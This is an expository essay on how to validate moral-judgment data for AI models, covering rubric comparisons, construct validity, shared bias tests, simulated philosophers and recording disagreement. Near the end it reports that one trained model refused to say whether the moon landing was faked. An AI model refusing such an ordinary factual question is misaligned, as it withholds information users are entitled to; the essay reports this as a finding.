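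In one dilemma, the philosophers' rubric and GPT-5.4's rubric each missed substantial points. Alex, a music journalist, must decide whether to write an anniversary article about a band whose singer faces credible allegations of misconduct. The philosophers' rubric included the points that the other band members may be blameless and that another journalist might write the article anyway. GPT-5.4's rubric omitted both, but it included two points that the philosophers' rubric lacked, that Alex's lifelong love of the band could be a conflict of interest and that Alex could consult an editor.

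Zhu and Lazar also checked whether the human criteria followed the benchmark's rules. Under those rules, a criterion should be general enough for most good answers to meet it, rather than specific to one line of argument. GPT-5.4 checked all 11,450 human criteria for the 500 public dilemmas and proposed a new version of any that broke this rule. Gemini 3.1 Pro then accepted or replaced each new version. Together they changed 5,043 criteria, or 44%. When Zhu and Lazar rescored the same answers with the revised rubrics, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

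For example, one criterion required an answer to explain that refusing medication would leave the user's therapist unsure how to proceed. Many good answers could discuss the refusal without making that point. Under the revised criterion, an answer should discuss the practical implications of refusing, including the effect on future treatment.

The wording of a criterion affected the score even when a human and a model had made much the same point. Zhu and Lazar found 5,181 pairs of matching criteria and scored both members of each pair on the same answer. Answers met the human version 81.4% of the time and the model's version 89.4% of the time. One answer about taking a German shepherd to college failed a human criterion that required it to assess "honestly" whether a dormitory room was "suitable and humane" for the dog. It passed GPT-5.4's matching criterion, which only required it to consider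 the dog's welfare and whether the setting was suitable.

If the 44% figure is roughly right, the second experts let thousands of faulty criteria through, even though their instructions repeated the generality rule. The kappa of 0.75 could not have shown this, because two experts can agree perfectly on whether an answer meets an overly narrow criterion.

### Limits of the comparison

AI judges did most of the matching, and the results depend heavily on the method. In the first comparison, Mistral 7B, a small and old model, captured 85.7% of the human content, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro's 83.6%. Perhaps most of the philosophers' points are obvious, but the judge may also have accepted loose matches. One way to check would be to compare each human rubric with a model's rubric for a different dilemma, where a strict judge should find very few matches. Measured by textual similarity across all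 500 dilemmas, 46.5% of the distinct human points had no close counterpart among the models' criteria. That measure can miss matches between differently worded points, so the true share of uncovered content probably lies between the two estimates.

The ratio of 2.26 to 1 partly reflects the length of the rubrics. In a different sample of 100 dilemmas, GPT-5.4 wrote about 36 criteria per dilemma, compared with the philosophers' 23, and had the highest ratio of unique criteria, at 4.44 to 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rubrics were about as long as the philosophers', and it had the lowest ratio, at 1.63 to 1. GPT-5.4 also judged which criteria were unique, including its own. However, Zhu and Lazar deliberately chose dilemmas that favoured the humans, which makes the ratio a more conservative estimate.

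More considerations are not necessarily better ones. Zhu and Lazar had another model sort the unique criteria by topic:

| Main topic of the criterion | Human-only | Model-only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consequences, harm or benefit | 917 | 878 |
| Practical wisdom or framing | 542 | 2,559 |
| Uncertainty and the limits of one's knowledge | 285 | 829 |
| Duties, rights or autonomy | 237 | 397 |
| Obligations of a role | 176 | 173 |

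Almost two-thirds of the models' surplus comes from criteria about practical wisdom and framing, such as presenting both sides fairly or suggesting concrete steps. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that some of these may not count as substantive moral content. Excluding the category lowers the ratio from 2.26 to about 1.6. The models still had more unique criteria about duties and rights, and deception or manipulation came up 185 times in their criteria, compared with 23 times in the philosophers'. The philosophers more often raised effects on institutions and the public. These counts don't show which omissions mattered most, since missing one point about consent could be worse than missing ten about presentation.

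The generality test has its own problems. In a sample of 100 dilemmas, three AI judges unanimously failed only 23.8% of the human criteria, far fewer than the 44% that GPT-5.4 and Gemini changed across the whole public set. GPT-5.4, the strictest judge, rejected 48% of the human criteria, but it also rejected 31% of the model-written ones. The philosophers also had conflicting instructions to make each criterion general enough for most good answers but "highly specific to the moral case", and the test checked only for generality.

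Some of the rise in scores after the revision is also to be expected, because broader criteria are easier to meet. On the criteria that the models rewrote, three leading models' average score rose from 58.5 to 96.3. Nearly all answers now pass, so the criteria can hardly separate good reasoning from adequate reasoning. The increase is good evidence that narrow wording had lowered the original scores, but much weaker evidence that the models reason well.

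Broadening a criterion can also remove an insight. Suppose one ethicist notices that the user heard about the falsified record only from the colleague's rival, and writes a criterion about it. Most good answers might not mention this, so a reviewer who applies the generality rule strictly would delete the criterion or reduce it to a vague request to consider the evidence. The rule prevents unfair deductions, but it also favours considerations that occur to most people.

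### What nobody writes down

An omission can be a form of shared bias. If none of the nine ethicists thinks to ask how the user learned about the falsification, their rubrics will all agree in leaving that question out. Reviewers can object to a wrong criterion, but a missing one isn't on the list of items they rate, so disagreement about it can't lower an agreement score.

Two independently written lists of criteria can help estimate how many criteria both omit. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They mark the fish in one catch and count how many of them turn up in the next. Suppose two ethicists each write 20 criteria without seeing the other's list, and 16 are the same. The estimated total is 20 × 20 / 16, or 25. Together they have found 24 different criteria, so about one is missing. This method doesn't work if the second expert edits the first expert's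 rubric, because the two lists are then not independent.

Writing the lists independently isn't enough if the ethicists learned from the same source. Suppose that 40 considerations matter but their textbook covers only 22, and each ethicist picks 20 of those at random. They will have about 18 in common, which gives an estimated total of about 22. The lists will seem nearly complete together, even though 18 considerations are missing from both. Closer agreement lowers the estimate of what is missing, whether the lists are complete or have the same gaps.

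Adding models to the panel can expose some of these gaps, as the conflict of interest in the music case shows. But models learn from human writing and resemble one another. In the study by Machidon and colleagues, leading models overlapped more in the principles they chose than the human annotators did. Eleven models therefore probably amount to far fewer than eleven independent readers. A person with different experience may be more useful than another model or another philosopher. For example, someone who had once been the confused climber might notice at once that nobody had asked what Alex wanted.

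## Ways to test moral data other than agreement

To detect a shared omission, a one-sided casebook or a loaded phrase, a developer needs evidence that would differ if the label were wrong. Psychologists have the same problem when they test for anxiety or intelligence, which they can't observe directly, and they have worked out what kinds of evidence to collect.

### Validity as an argument

An employer can check whether a test predicts job performance by comparing applicants' scores with how well they later do the job. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) addresses the harder case, where no available measure is good enough to serve as the standard.

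They imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. A psychologist can separate these explanations by collecting facts that the two predict differently. If the test measures anxiety, people with high scores should also seem tense to their friends. If it measures ambition, scores should be related to career goals. In the example, the scores are related to tenseness but hardly at all to career goals, so anxiety is the better explanation.

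The nine ethicists' answers also have competing explanations. They may have said yes because the assistant should urge a report, or because they all learned from the casebook in which every silent worker caused a disaster. If the casebook explains their answers, experts who trained on other cases should say yes less often, and the nine should favour reporting even when the false record could not hurt anyone. A developer can check both predictions.

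On this view, a developer argues for validity using several kinds of evidence. The psychologist Samuel Messick treated these as parts of one overall judgment about what a score means. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists follow the validation steps Cronbach and Meehl recommended, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

### Four kinds of evidence

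| Kind of validity | Question | Possible test for items about whistleblowing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Content | Do the data cover everything the target includes? | Ask safety engineers and injured workers to list what matters, and look for gaps |
| Convergent | Do the labels match other valid measures of the same thing? | Compare the labels with an engineering board's rulings on similar cases |
| Discriminant | Are the labels free of things they shouldn't reflect? | See whether the colleague's age or the length of the item predicts the label |
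| Predictive | Do the labels predict what they ought to predict? | See whether they predict what new users accept after hearing both sides |

Board rulings are a relevant comparison if the developer wants the data to reflect the engineers' professional standard, and users' reactions are relevant if the developer wants it to reflect the public's considered judgment. Neither comparison would settle what morality requires.

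A dataset can have good labels and still leave out much of what it should cover. *TenetBench* (Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models help users break their professions' codes of ethics. It examines only the text of a model's answer, so it leaves out duties that a person could break only through later conduct. A reader went through 745 clauses from such codes and found only 155, about one in five, that a text could break. A good score on this test is therefore no evidence about the other four-fifths of the clauses.

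Another way to check the content is to hide the intended labels and ask experts what each item is about. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026), nine clinicians sorted 576 written replies by which of six beliefs each one expressed. Individual clinicians matched the answer key on 66.0% to 97.6% of the replies. They confused beliefs about different subjects in 19.6% of their judgments, but confused opposite beliefs about the same subject in only 0.91%. An overall agreement score would not have shown which distinctions were unclear.

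Predictive tests can be circular. A developer might train a model on most of the ethicists' labels and find that it predicts the rest well. But if the casebook slanted all the labels, the model can predict them accurately by learning the slant. To avoid this, the model needs to predict something that the same ethicists did not produce.

### What annotation teams check

In late 2025, Harvey and colleagues interviewed ten people who held research roles in North America. The interviewees' projects covered law, education and general machine learning, and nine of the ten had managed annotation. Harvey and colleagues also reviewed 132 papers on annotation quality.

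| Check | Interviewees who described it |
| --- | --- |
| Reading a sample of labels to see if they look right | 8 |
| Calculating agreement between raters | 7 |
| Comparing labels with a set of trusted answers | 4 |
| Basing the guidelines on an established theory | 3 |
| Testing whether labels reflect something irrelevant | 0 |

The researchers interviewed ten people picked for their varied experience, so the interviews can't show how common each check is in the industry. But the order is plausible, because the most popular checks are also the easiest. Reading a sample requires no second panel or outside data, but it is unlikely to expose a shared bias, since a reader with the same bias will think the labels look right. The interviewees seldom wrote down or published the results.

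Comparing a dataset with other measures is also difficult, because researchers often can't tell whether two datasets were meant to measure the same thing. Harvey and colleagues cite a review of text collections labelled for negation, a third of which had no annotation guidelines. Moral datasets with no stated target would have the same problem.

Nobody reported a discriminant check, although one can take little effort. Harvey and colleagues cite a study in which models could predict which annotator had written an example in well-known tests of language understanding, so the examples also contained information about their writers. A developer could similarly train a simple model to predict the ethicists' labels from the colleague's job title alone. If it succeeded, the developer would have to ask whether job titles had influenced the ethicists.

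### Five tests for a shared bias

Each of the following tests changes something that a particular bias depends on, and each would miss other biases.

| Test | Shared bias it could expose | What it would miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Give reworded or reordered items to separate halves of the panel | The pull of a phrase or of the previous item | Errors the experts make under any wording |
| Ask a second panel with different training | A profession's doctrine or standard examples | Beliefs that both groups hold |
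| Ask the same people again after some weeks | A temporary influence, such as a scandal in the news | Settled errors |
| Collect written reasons before verdicts | A false premise, or a question nobody asked | Influences that people don't notice in themselves |
| Plant irrelevant details in the items | Prejudice about those details | Prejudice about anything else |

**Rewording.** Suppose the developer describes the same falsified record in two ways. One version asks whether the assistant should urge the user "to report the falsified record", and the other whether it should urge the user "to inform on the colleague". First, people who will not take part in the test confirm that the two versions state the same facts. The developer then recruits 40 ethicists and randomly gives each version to 20 of them. The results might be:

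| Wording | Yes | No |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Report the falsified record" | 18 | 2 |
| "Inform on the colleague" | 9 | 11 |

If wording made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance only about 0.6% of the time. At these rates, a majority of nine ethicists would almost certainly say yes to the first version, but would say no to the second about 62% of the time. The gap counts against the label "yes" but doesn't show that "no" is right, so the developer should look for a more neutral description or record the item as unresolved.

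The original panel of nine would be too small for this test. If all five readers of one version said yes and the four readers of the other split evenly, chance alone would produce that result about one time in six. Even a test with 40 people can miss a real effect. If 18 of 20 said yes to one version and 17 of 20 to the other, the true gap could still be about 25 percentage points.

A developer can learn more from nine ethicists by testing many items at once. The panel could be split into two groups that read 50 items in the same wording and another 50 in wording that differs between the groups. If pairs of ethicists from different groups agreed on 85% of the first 50 items but only 65% of the others, the wording would be the likely cause. This would show a general weakness in the dataset, but not which labels were wrong.

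The way a developer records answers can distort the test. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) asked language models how wrong the actions in short stories were, using both plain questions and negative ones such as "Isn't this wrong?" When the models answered freely in sentences, their rankings had an average correlation of 0.63 with published human ratings under both forms. When the researchers read the judgments from preset answer words, the correlation was 0.60 for plain questions but 0.25 for negative ones. A "yes" to a negative question is easy to misread, so an apparent framing effect may be a recording error. The paper also warns that a high correlation with these human ratings does not show that the models' judgments are correct.

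**A second panel.** In the earlier calculation, a 10% chance that all nine ethicists relied on a single shared source cut the likelihood ratio of nine yeses to about 3.5. If nine more ethicists were added who might rely on that same source, the ratio for a unanimous yes from all eighteen would fall to 2.4. But if the second panel were nine safety inspectors with the same accuracy and a separate 10% chance of relying on a shared source, and they also all said yes, the two panels' ratios would multiply to about 12.5.

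If the panels disagree, the developer learns that something is wrong but not what. Cronbach and Meehl make this point about two tests that should correlate but don't. The fault could lie in either test or in the idea of what they measure. The summary ratings from the two panels described earlier didn't show where the fault lay. The panels' reasons can help find it. If the ethicists appeal to a duty to protect others and the inspectors reply that reports without a second witness get thrown out, the developer can check the inspectors' claim.

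Few of the people whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed had asked raters to rate the same items again. One interviewee responded to the idea with "Like, check over your own work?" Researchers have not agreed on how long to wait between ratings. Raters can remember their answers if the gap is too short, but their understanding of the task may change if it is long. Harvey and colleagues also suggest letting raters mark an item as impossible to judge, which helps distinguish items with too little information from unclear instructions.

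Asking for reasons before verdicts makes it harder for an ethicist to choose an answer and then look for support. It also lets others examine the reasons. If all nine ethicists wrote that silence about safety records usually ends in disaster, a safety researcher could check whether it does. But the ethicists might leave out what influenced them, and the experiments on order effects suggest that asking philosophers to reflect doesn't reliably remove a bias.

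**Planted details.** In half of the copies, the developer could add that the colleague supports a rival football team, which should not change anyone's answer. A good test also includes a change that should matter, because a panel that skims every item would miss the football detail and seem fair. The developer could change the safety record to a record of who used the car park and see whether fewer experts want the user to report it.

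Anichkov and colleagues used a change of this second kind to test an AI judge that decides whether a model's answer breaks a clause of a professional code. They replaced the clause with one from another profession's code and kept the answer the same. After the replacement, 91.3% of the judge's "broken" verdicts changed to "not broken". The judge was therefore mostly applying the clause it was given, rather than a general sense of what is unacceptable. Some of the "broken" verdicts that didn't change may be correct, because one answer can break the rules of two professions.

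In all these tests, a developer who sees a bad result can adjust the procedure until the result improves. Anichkov and colleagues also guarded against this by finalizing the judge's instructions before any human had labelled the data and not changing them afterwards.

### Checking that a judgment is moral

People can agree that one action is better than another without judging it morally. An ethicist might think the user should report the falsified record because the user could lose their job for hiding it, which is a judgment about the user's own interests. If several of the nine yeses were given for this reason, the label would overstate the moral case for reporting.

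Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) had to rule out such confusions in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, which tests whether 14 language models have internal components that specialise in moral judgment. They wrote pairs of short phrases in which one was morally better than the other, such as "comforting a crying child at the playground" and "mocking a crying child at the playground". Other pairs differed by a non-moral standard: self-interest, etiquette, beauty, or the quality of someone's reasoning. A third group described things or situations without judging anyone's conduct.

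Five annotators rated 242 pairs without knowing which group each pair belonged to. For each pair, they chose the better version and said whether anyone's conduct was being judged. If so, they scored how much each of the five standards accounted for the difference, from 0 to 3. An earlier form asked them to pick a single standard, but Liga and colleagues replaced it before anyone returned it. Separate scores let an annotator report that the conduct was both immoral and rude.

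The acceptance rule then made the standards compete. Liga and colleagues kept a moral pair only if it met three conditions:

- At least four of the five annotators chose the intended version as better.
- At least four gave the moral standard a higher score than any other.
- The median moral score was 2 or more.

They fixed the rule before collecting any ratings. It kept 80 of the 89 moral pairs, 107 of the 113 pairs with non-moral standards and all 40 descriptive pairs. All 15 rejected pairs failed on the kind of standard, and none on which version was better.

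Annotators agreed more on which version was better (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.977) than on which standard applied (0.738). Without the extra questions, a developer would have seen near-perfect agreement on the verdicts and missed the uncertainty about which standard they reflected.

The non-moral control pairs also affected the main result, because the components that had seemed to specialise in moral judgment contributed just as much when the models judged etiquette or self-interest. Without these pairs, the researchers could have mistaken components that judge good and bad conduct in general for a specifically moral faculty.

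The rule has limits as a model for validating moral data. Like the filter in ETHICS, it selects for agreement, so it removes cases in which moral and other considerations are closely balanced. The falsified-record case might well fail it, because the user's safety duties and career are both at stake. Passing the rule also shows only that people see a pair as moral, not that the version they prefer is morally better.

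### Testing moral skills separately

A verdict also depends on several skills, and experts may be better at some than at others. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) tested five of these skills in *Discerning What Matters*: spotting the morally relevant features of a case, weighing them, explaining why they matter, reaching an overall judgment, and noticing what further information is needed.

The first experiment used 12 cases from published research. Six language models and a group of lay people answered the same five questions about each case. Then 590 other lay people compared the answers in pairs and said which was better on each skill. No model did significantly worse than the lay people on any skill, and four did significantly better at spotting relevant features.

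Published cases usually contain few irrelevant details, so the writer has already done much of the work of identifying what matters. In the second experiment, the researchers used 12 new cases that included irrelevant details and avoided morally loaded words, and they added answers from professional philosophers. This time, three of the models were significantly worse than lay people at spotting relevant features, and two were worse at weighing them.

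| Spotting relevant features | Published cases | New cases with irrelevant details |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models better than lay people | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Models worse than lay people | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Philosophers | Not tested | No significant difference from lay people |

The differences were modest. The weakest model in the second experiment was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and its estimated score implies that assessors would prefer the lay answer about 59% of the time. The six models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the result doesn't show how well current models would do. The planted details may not be the only cause of the decline, because the models also could not have seen the new cases in training.

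The philosophers did not outperform lay people on any of the five skills. This surprised the researchers, and it seems to count against the idea that philosophers are at least better at finding the relevant considerations. But lay people judged the answers, and they may not have recognised a subtle point as an improvement. The researchers had also picked the best of several human answers for each case, which could have hidden a difference between the average philosopher and the average lay person. In the end, the study used only nine philosophers' answers. It is better evidence that ordinary readers don't notice philosophers' expertise than that philosophers have none.

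Agreement among the assessors was also limited. On average, 73% of them chose the more popular answer in a comparison. With eight assessors per comparison, random choices would have produced about 64%.

For a developer, the method may be more useful than the rankings. The nine ethicists could read a long message in which the user mentions the falsified record among complaints about shifts, parking and a broken coffee machine. The user would also mention in passing that they heard about the record from the colleague's rival. If all nine missed the rival, the developer would know that their agreement didn't reflect a full reading of the case.

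### AI models as a second panel

Hiring a second panel of professionals is expensive, so a developer might use language models instead. Models can rate thousands of items in an hour, and the developer can instruct them to answer as philosophers with different backgrounds.

Shi and Haupt (2026) compared such simulated philosophers with real ones in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*. They collected the profiles of 277 professional philosophers and their published answers to a survey of 100 philosophical questions. They then gave each model a philosopher's university, doctorate and specialities, and asked it to answer as that person. They tested seven models, one of them a retrained version of another.

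| | Real philosophers | Simulated philosophers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average variance of the answers to a question | 0.062 | 0.026 to 0.043 |
| Strongest correlation between a profile detail and a view | 0.57 | 0.66 to 0.93 |
| Variation explained by the six main dimensions of disagreement | 22.4% | 28.0% to 33.5% |

The simulated philosophers disagreed less than real ones, and their views were easier to predict from their specialities. In a larger survey of 1,785 philosophers, specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 percentage points more likely than others to favour an Aristotelian account of practical reason. In the models' answers, the gap averaged 69 points. The models seem to have exaggerated a modest link between speciality and opinion.

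Simulated philosophers' answers to different questions were also too strongly correlated, so one opinion predicted their other opinions better than it would for a real philosopher. The models often correlated the wrong pairs of questions, and their pattern of correlations matched the human pattern at only 0.04 to 0.16. Part of that mismatch may come from the human data, because 81% of the philosophers' answers were missing.

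We should expect some loss of variety even from a well-informed model. Suppose 70% of philosophers with a certain profile think the assistant should urge a report. A model that gives the most likely answer for each of them will say yes every time. Nine simulated philosophers would then always be unanimous, whereas nine real ones would all say yes only about 4% of the time. Shi and Haupt used the setting that makes a model's answers least random, which probably increased this effect. They did not test whether more random settings would restore realistic disagreement.

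Retraining one model on philosophers' earlier survey answers brought the overall strength of its correlations closer to the human level. But the retrained model gave the same answer for every simulated philosopher on each of 15 questions, and the average variance fell from 0.042 to 0.028.

Other research has found similar problems with simulated members of the public. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites several studies in which simulated samples varied too little or reduced groups to caricatures. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) scored how well simulated surveys reproduced the statistical properties of real ones. Real answers scored 0.886, a standard statistical model without AI scored 0.824, and the language models scored between 0.510 and 0.813. The best models' total scores were within the range of a second sample of real people,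 but their distributions of answers were clearly less realistic. Better prompts may not be enough, since *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports that helping a model match individuals can make its overall distribution worse.

Models are better at applying a clear standard than at simulating particular people, which is harder. Liga and colleagues had three recent models rate the 242 pairs of phrases under the same instructions as the annotators. All three passed a test of whether a model agrees with the other raters about as well as each human does. One of the five annotators would have failed it. On the 228 pairs where people clearly agreed on the standard, each model gave the same answer as the people did at least 224 times.

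The models were less useful for the doubtful pairs. They agreed with each other on the kind of standard more than the annotators did (alpha of 0.95, compared with 0.74), but as a group the three models would have kept 14 of the 15 pairs that people rejected. Some groups of three annotators would also have kept 14, but others would have kept as few as three.

A panel of models is therefore poor evidence that a disputed label is right, especially since models trained on philosophers' writing may reproduce the ethicists' errors. Models are more useful for finding problems. People can use them to generate rewordings or, as in the comparison of rubrics, to find considerations that the philosophers left out, and then judge each suggestion themselves.

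### The regress objection

All these tests rely on further moral judgments. The rewording test assumes that "reporting" and "informing on" describe the same act for moral purposes. The planted detail is useful only if the colleague's football team is morally irrelevant. A second panel helps only if its members have decent moral judgment. A critic may ask why we should trust anyone about these assumptions if we can't trust nine ethicists about the falsified record. Checking the assumptions would require more moral judgments, and so on without end.

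Cronbach and Meehl faced a version of this problem. A psychologist might test a measure of rigidity against psychiatrists' ratings, but the ratings might be no better than the measure. They wrote of the "infinite frustration" of relating every standard to some more ultimate one. They proposed asking which explanation fits all the evidence instead of looking for a final standard.

They compare this to the history of the thermometer. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly matched how hot things felt. But thermometers gave more consistent results than touch did, such as nearly the same melting point for every sample of a material. A theory of heat later explained why they worked. People then used thermometers to correct their sense of touch, even though touch had been the original standard.

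Similarly, we can reply to the critic that the assumptions behind a test can be much more secure than the label it tests. Almost everyone who disagrees about reporting the colleague will agree that football is irrelevant to the question. The tests also miss different errors. Rewording a case can reveal that a loaded phrase misled both the ethicists and the inspectors. It won't reveal an error that the ethicists learned from a casebook and repeat under every wording, but comparing their answers with the inspectors' might, since the inspectors may never have read the casebook. An error is less likely to survive both tests than either one alone, so passing both is some evidence for the label even though neither test is beyond doubt.

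The comparison with thermometers still makes moral tests look better than they are. Physicists could use melting points, a regularity that did not depend on anyone's opinion about heat, but moral tests have no equivalent. These tests can make our moral judgments more consistent with one another, but consistent judgments can still be wrong.

These tests can miss an error that nearly everyone shares. In a society where nearly everyone accepted slavery, a panel could have defended it however the question was worded and given the same answer a month later. A second panel from another profession might have agreed. Only someone who rejected the shared belief would have found the error, and the developer might not have considered that person an expert.

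The tests also don't determine whose judgment the assistant should follow. Suppose nine safety engineers say that the assistant should urge a report because their code requires it, while a representative sample of the public would rather it suggested a private talk first. Both results could hold up under rewording, repetition and planted details, and the developer would still have to choose between them.

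## Recording disagreement and widening who judges

A developer who can't choose between the engineers and the public could record both groups' judgments instead of picking one as the label. The developer could also do this when a single panel disagrees. Suppose six of the nine ethicists say the assistant should urge its user to report the falsified safety record, and three say it shouldn't. The developer could keep all nine answers, along with who gave each one and why, and decide later how to use them.

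### Three ways to record a six-to-three split

A majority vote turns the split into "yes", the same label a unanimous panel would produce. Averaging the yes-or-no answers gives 0.67, the share who said yes, which shows the size of the split but not who dissented. Averaging graded ratings can hide even the split, as when one psychiatrist's 4 and another's 2 became a 3.

| Record | Entry for the falsified record | What the entry leaves out |
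| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority label | Yes | Whether anyone disagreed |
| Average | 0.67 | Who disagreed, and why |
| All nine judgments | Six yes and three no, with each ethicist's background and reasons | What people outside the panel think |

The choice affects what a model learns. Suppose the developer trains a model to predict the ethicists' answers, and the model gives "yes" a probability of p. A common training method penalises the model by −ln p for each "yes" in the data and −ln(1 − p) for each "no". If the data contain only the majority label, the penalty is lowest at p = 1, so training pushes the model towards certainty. If they contain all nine answers, the total penalty is:

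−6 ln p − 3 ln(1 − p)

This is lowest at p = 2/3, the share of ethicists who said yes. The developer can also use the distribution for testing. A model that always answers "yes" scores 100% against the majority label, but its rate of "yes" answers is 33 percentage points higher than the panel's.

Nine answers are only a rough guide to opinion outside the panel. Even if the nine were a random sample of ethicists, a six-to-three split would be consistent with anywhere from about 30% to 93% of the profession favouring a report.

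### Which disagreements are worth keeping

Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, argue that standard practice removes disagreement at several points. Developers recruit people who think alike, take majority votes, average away minority opinions, and publish only the final labels. Fazelpour and Fleisher call the removal of relevant disagreement "perspectival homogenization." In the homogenization described earlier, training makes experts' opinions more alike, whereas here the experts still disagree but the finished data no longer show it.

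They give four reasons, apart from fairness, why disagreement can help people find the right answer. People with different backgrounds know different things and are less likely to make the same mistakes. People who have faced an injustice and thought about it with others in the same position may notice harms that everyone else misses. When raters label hate speech, these people may be in the minority, so a majority vote discards the best-informed judgments. Arguing also makes each side give reasons and look for flaws in the other's. Finally, disagreement among competent people is a reason to be less confident in a label.

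These reasons apply to factual questions as well as moral ones, but they don't justify keeping every minority opinion, and Fazelpour and Fleisher say that some aren't worth keeping. They also warn against assuming that anyone from a marginalised group has the relevant insight, since people gain it through reflection and shared experience.

Their main practical suggestion is to collect reasons along with judgments. Suppose one of the three dissenting ethicists misread the dates and thinks the colleague was correcting an honest mistake. The developer can point out the misreading and ask again. Another dissenter has worked with whistleblowers and says that hotlines like this company's often pass names to managers. That is a factual claim, and if it is true, some of the six may change their minds. The last dissenter accepts all the facts but gives more weight to loyalty. No further fact will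 settle that disagreement, so the developer should record it.

Fazelpour and Fleisher also want raters to interact, because isolated raters can't learn from one another. This conflicts with the need for independence, since discussion can lead raters to share the same error. A developer could get some of both benefits by collecting independent judgments first, then showing everyone the reasons without the vote count, asking them to judge again, and keeping both sets of answers.

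Someone still has to decide which dissenting answers are mistakes. A developer who learned from the one-sided casebook might dismiss the point about hotlines as an excuse for silence. Keeping the original answers at least lets other people challenge that decision.

### Models on questions that divide people

In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models reproduce the divisions in human moral opinion. Their test set, the Moral Dilemma Dataset, comes from the same Reddit forum as the longer stories in ETHICS, but it includes the full split of opinion, not just near-unanimous cases.

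The researchers had a model rewrite the posts to remove the forum's style, then dropped any that still resembled forum posts. This left 1,618 real dilemmas with 51,776 human judgments, or about 32 each. Each judgment includes a verdict on whether the person acted acceptably and a reason for it. They asked each language model about a dilemma as many times as people had judged it, then compared the model's share of "acceptable" answers with the people's share.

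| Method | Average gap, all dilemmas | Average gap, most divided dilemmas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT models | 25 points | 34 points |
| Answers pooled from several models | 22 points | 31 points |
| Models given values that people commonly cite | 8 points | 5 points |

Models' answers came close to people's only where people largely agreed. This is partly arithmetic, because a model that always gives the majority's answer will have a gap equal to the size of the minority. That gap is 5 points for a 95–5 split and 50 for an even one. Russo and colleagues found that even the best models often repeated a single answer on divided dilemmas.

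The models also cited a narrower range of values. Ten values, including autonomy and care, made up 81.6% of the models' mentions, while people's ten most common values made up 35.2% of theirs. To widen the range, the researchers drew values at random, weighted by how often people cite them on a given topic, and told the models to judge by those values. This method produced the smaller gaps in the table's last row and, on 300 new dilemmas, reduced the gap from 24 points to 11.

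The low overall gap suggests that the method does more than make answers random, because tossing a coin would do very badly on clear cases. The 5-point gap on the most divided dilemmas is weaker evidence, since a coin would also match an even split.

The judgments come from one English-speaking forum whose users chose to take part, so they don't represent the public. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

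A dataset can also hide disagreement if raters have too few options. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports that the preferences of 15,000 people in five countries varied much more than the responses of 21 leading models. If a developer asks raters to choose between two replies that both recommend making a report, those who prefer a private talk can't express that, even if the dataset keeps every rating.

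### Feedback from different groups

If groups of people judge differently, recruiting different raters could produce a different model. Ali, Zhao and colleagues, in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, tested this with 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person read five replies to prompts about gender and rated each reply on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. The replies came from a model without safety training, so that some would be objectionable.

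Men rated the replies 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages probably describe odds rather than points on the scale, because they come from a regression for ordered ratings.

They then trained seven small and medium-sized models on feedback from each group. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by about 3.5 percentage points. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness by about 5 points, as did training on White participants' ratings instead of Black participants'. An AI judge that agreed with human experts 85% of the time scored the results.

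These effects are real but modest, and they don't show which group was right. Agreement within each group was also low. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44 in every group, well below the usual threshold even for tentative conclusions. A developer who replaced three of the nine ethicists with three women or three conservatives couldn't assume that the newcomers would agree about the falsified record.

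Ali and colleagues also compared ways of combining the ratings before training:

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity compared with no training |
| --- | --- |
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average for each reply | −0.229 |
| The majority's rating | −0.158 |
| The first rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only ratings on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. The paper presents this as evidence that disagreement contains useful information. The result for unanimous ratings only weakly supports this. Raters disagreed on about 85% of the replies, and dropping those left much less training data, which could explain the small effect. Majority voting may have lost data too, since three people using a five-point scale often have no majority.

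Averaging did almost as well as keeping every rating, so the experiment gives stronger evidence against majority votes than for preserving the whole distribution. Lower toxicity is also only one aim, and a less toxic model could still give the user bad advice about the colleague.

### Asking the public

Some developers have asked the public how their models should behave. Dai (2026) argues in *Who is the public?* that ordinary people have important things to say about their experiences with AI, but that decision makers rarely listen. On this view, the public is a source of knowledge. It may also have a claim to be heard because it has to live with the results.

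An early example was a 2023 exercise by the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project and Anthropic, the maker of Claude. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,002 American adults proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals. The researchers turned the most widely supported rules into a "constitution" and trained one model on it. They trained a second model the same way on Anthropic's own constitution.

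The two constitutions shared about half of their ideas. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities. The model trained on it showed less social bias than the other model on all nine dimensions of a standard test, and did about as well in language and mathematics. It was also more likely to answer some factual questions. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence, while the other model refused to answer. The researchers had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution.

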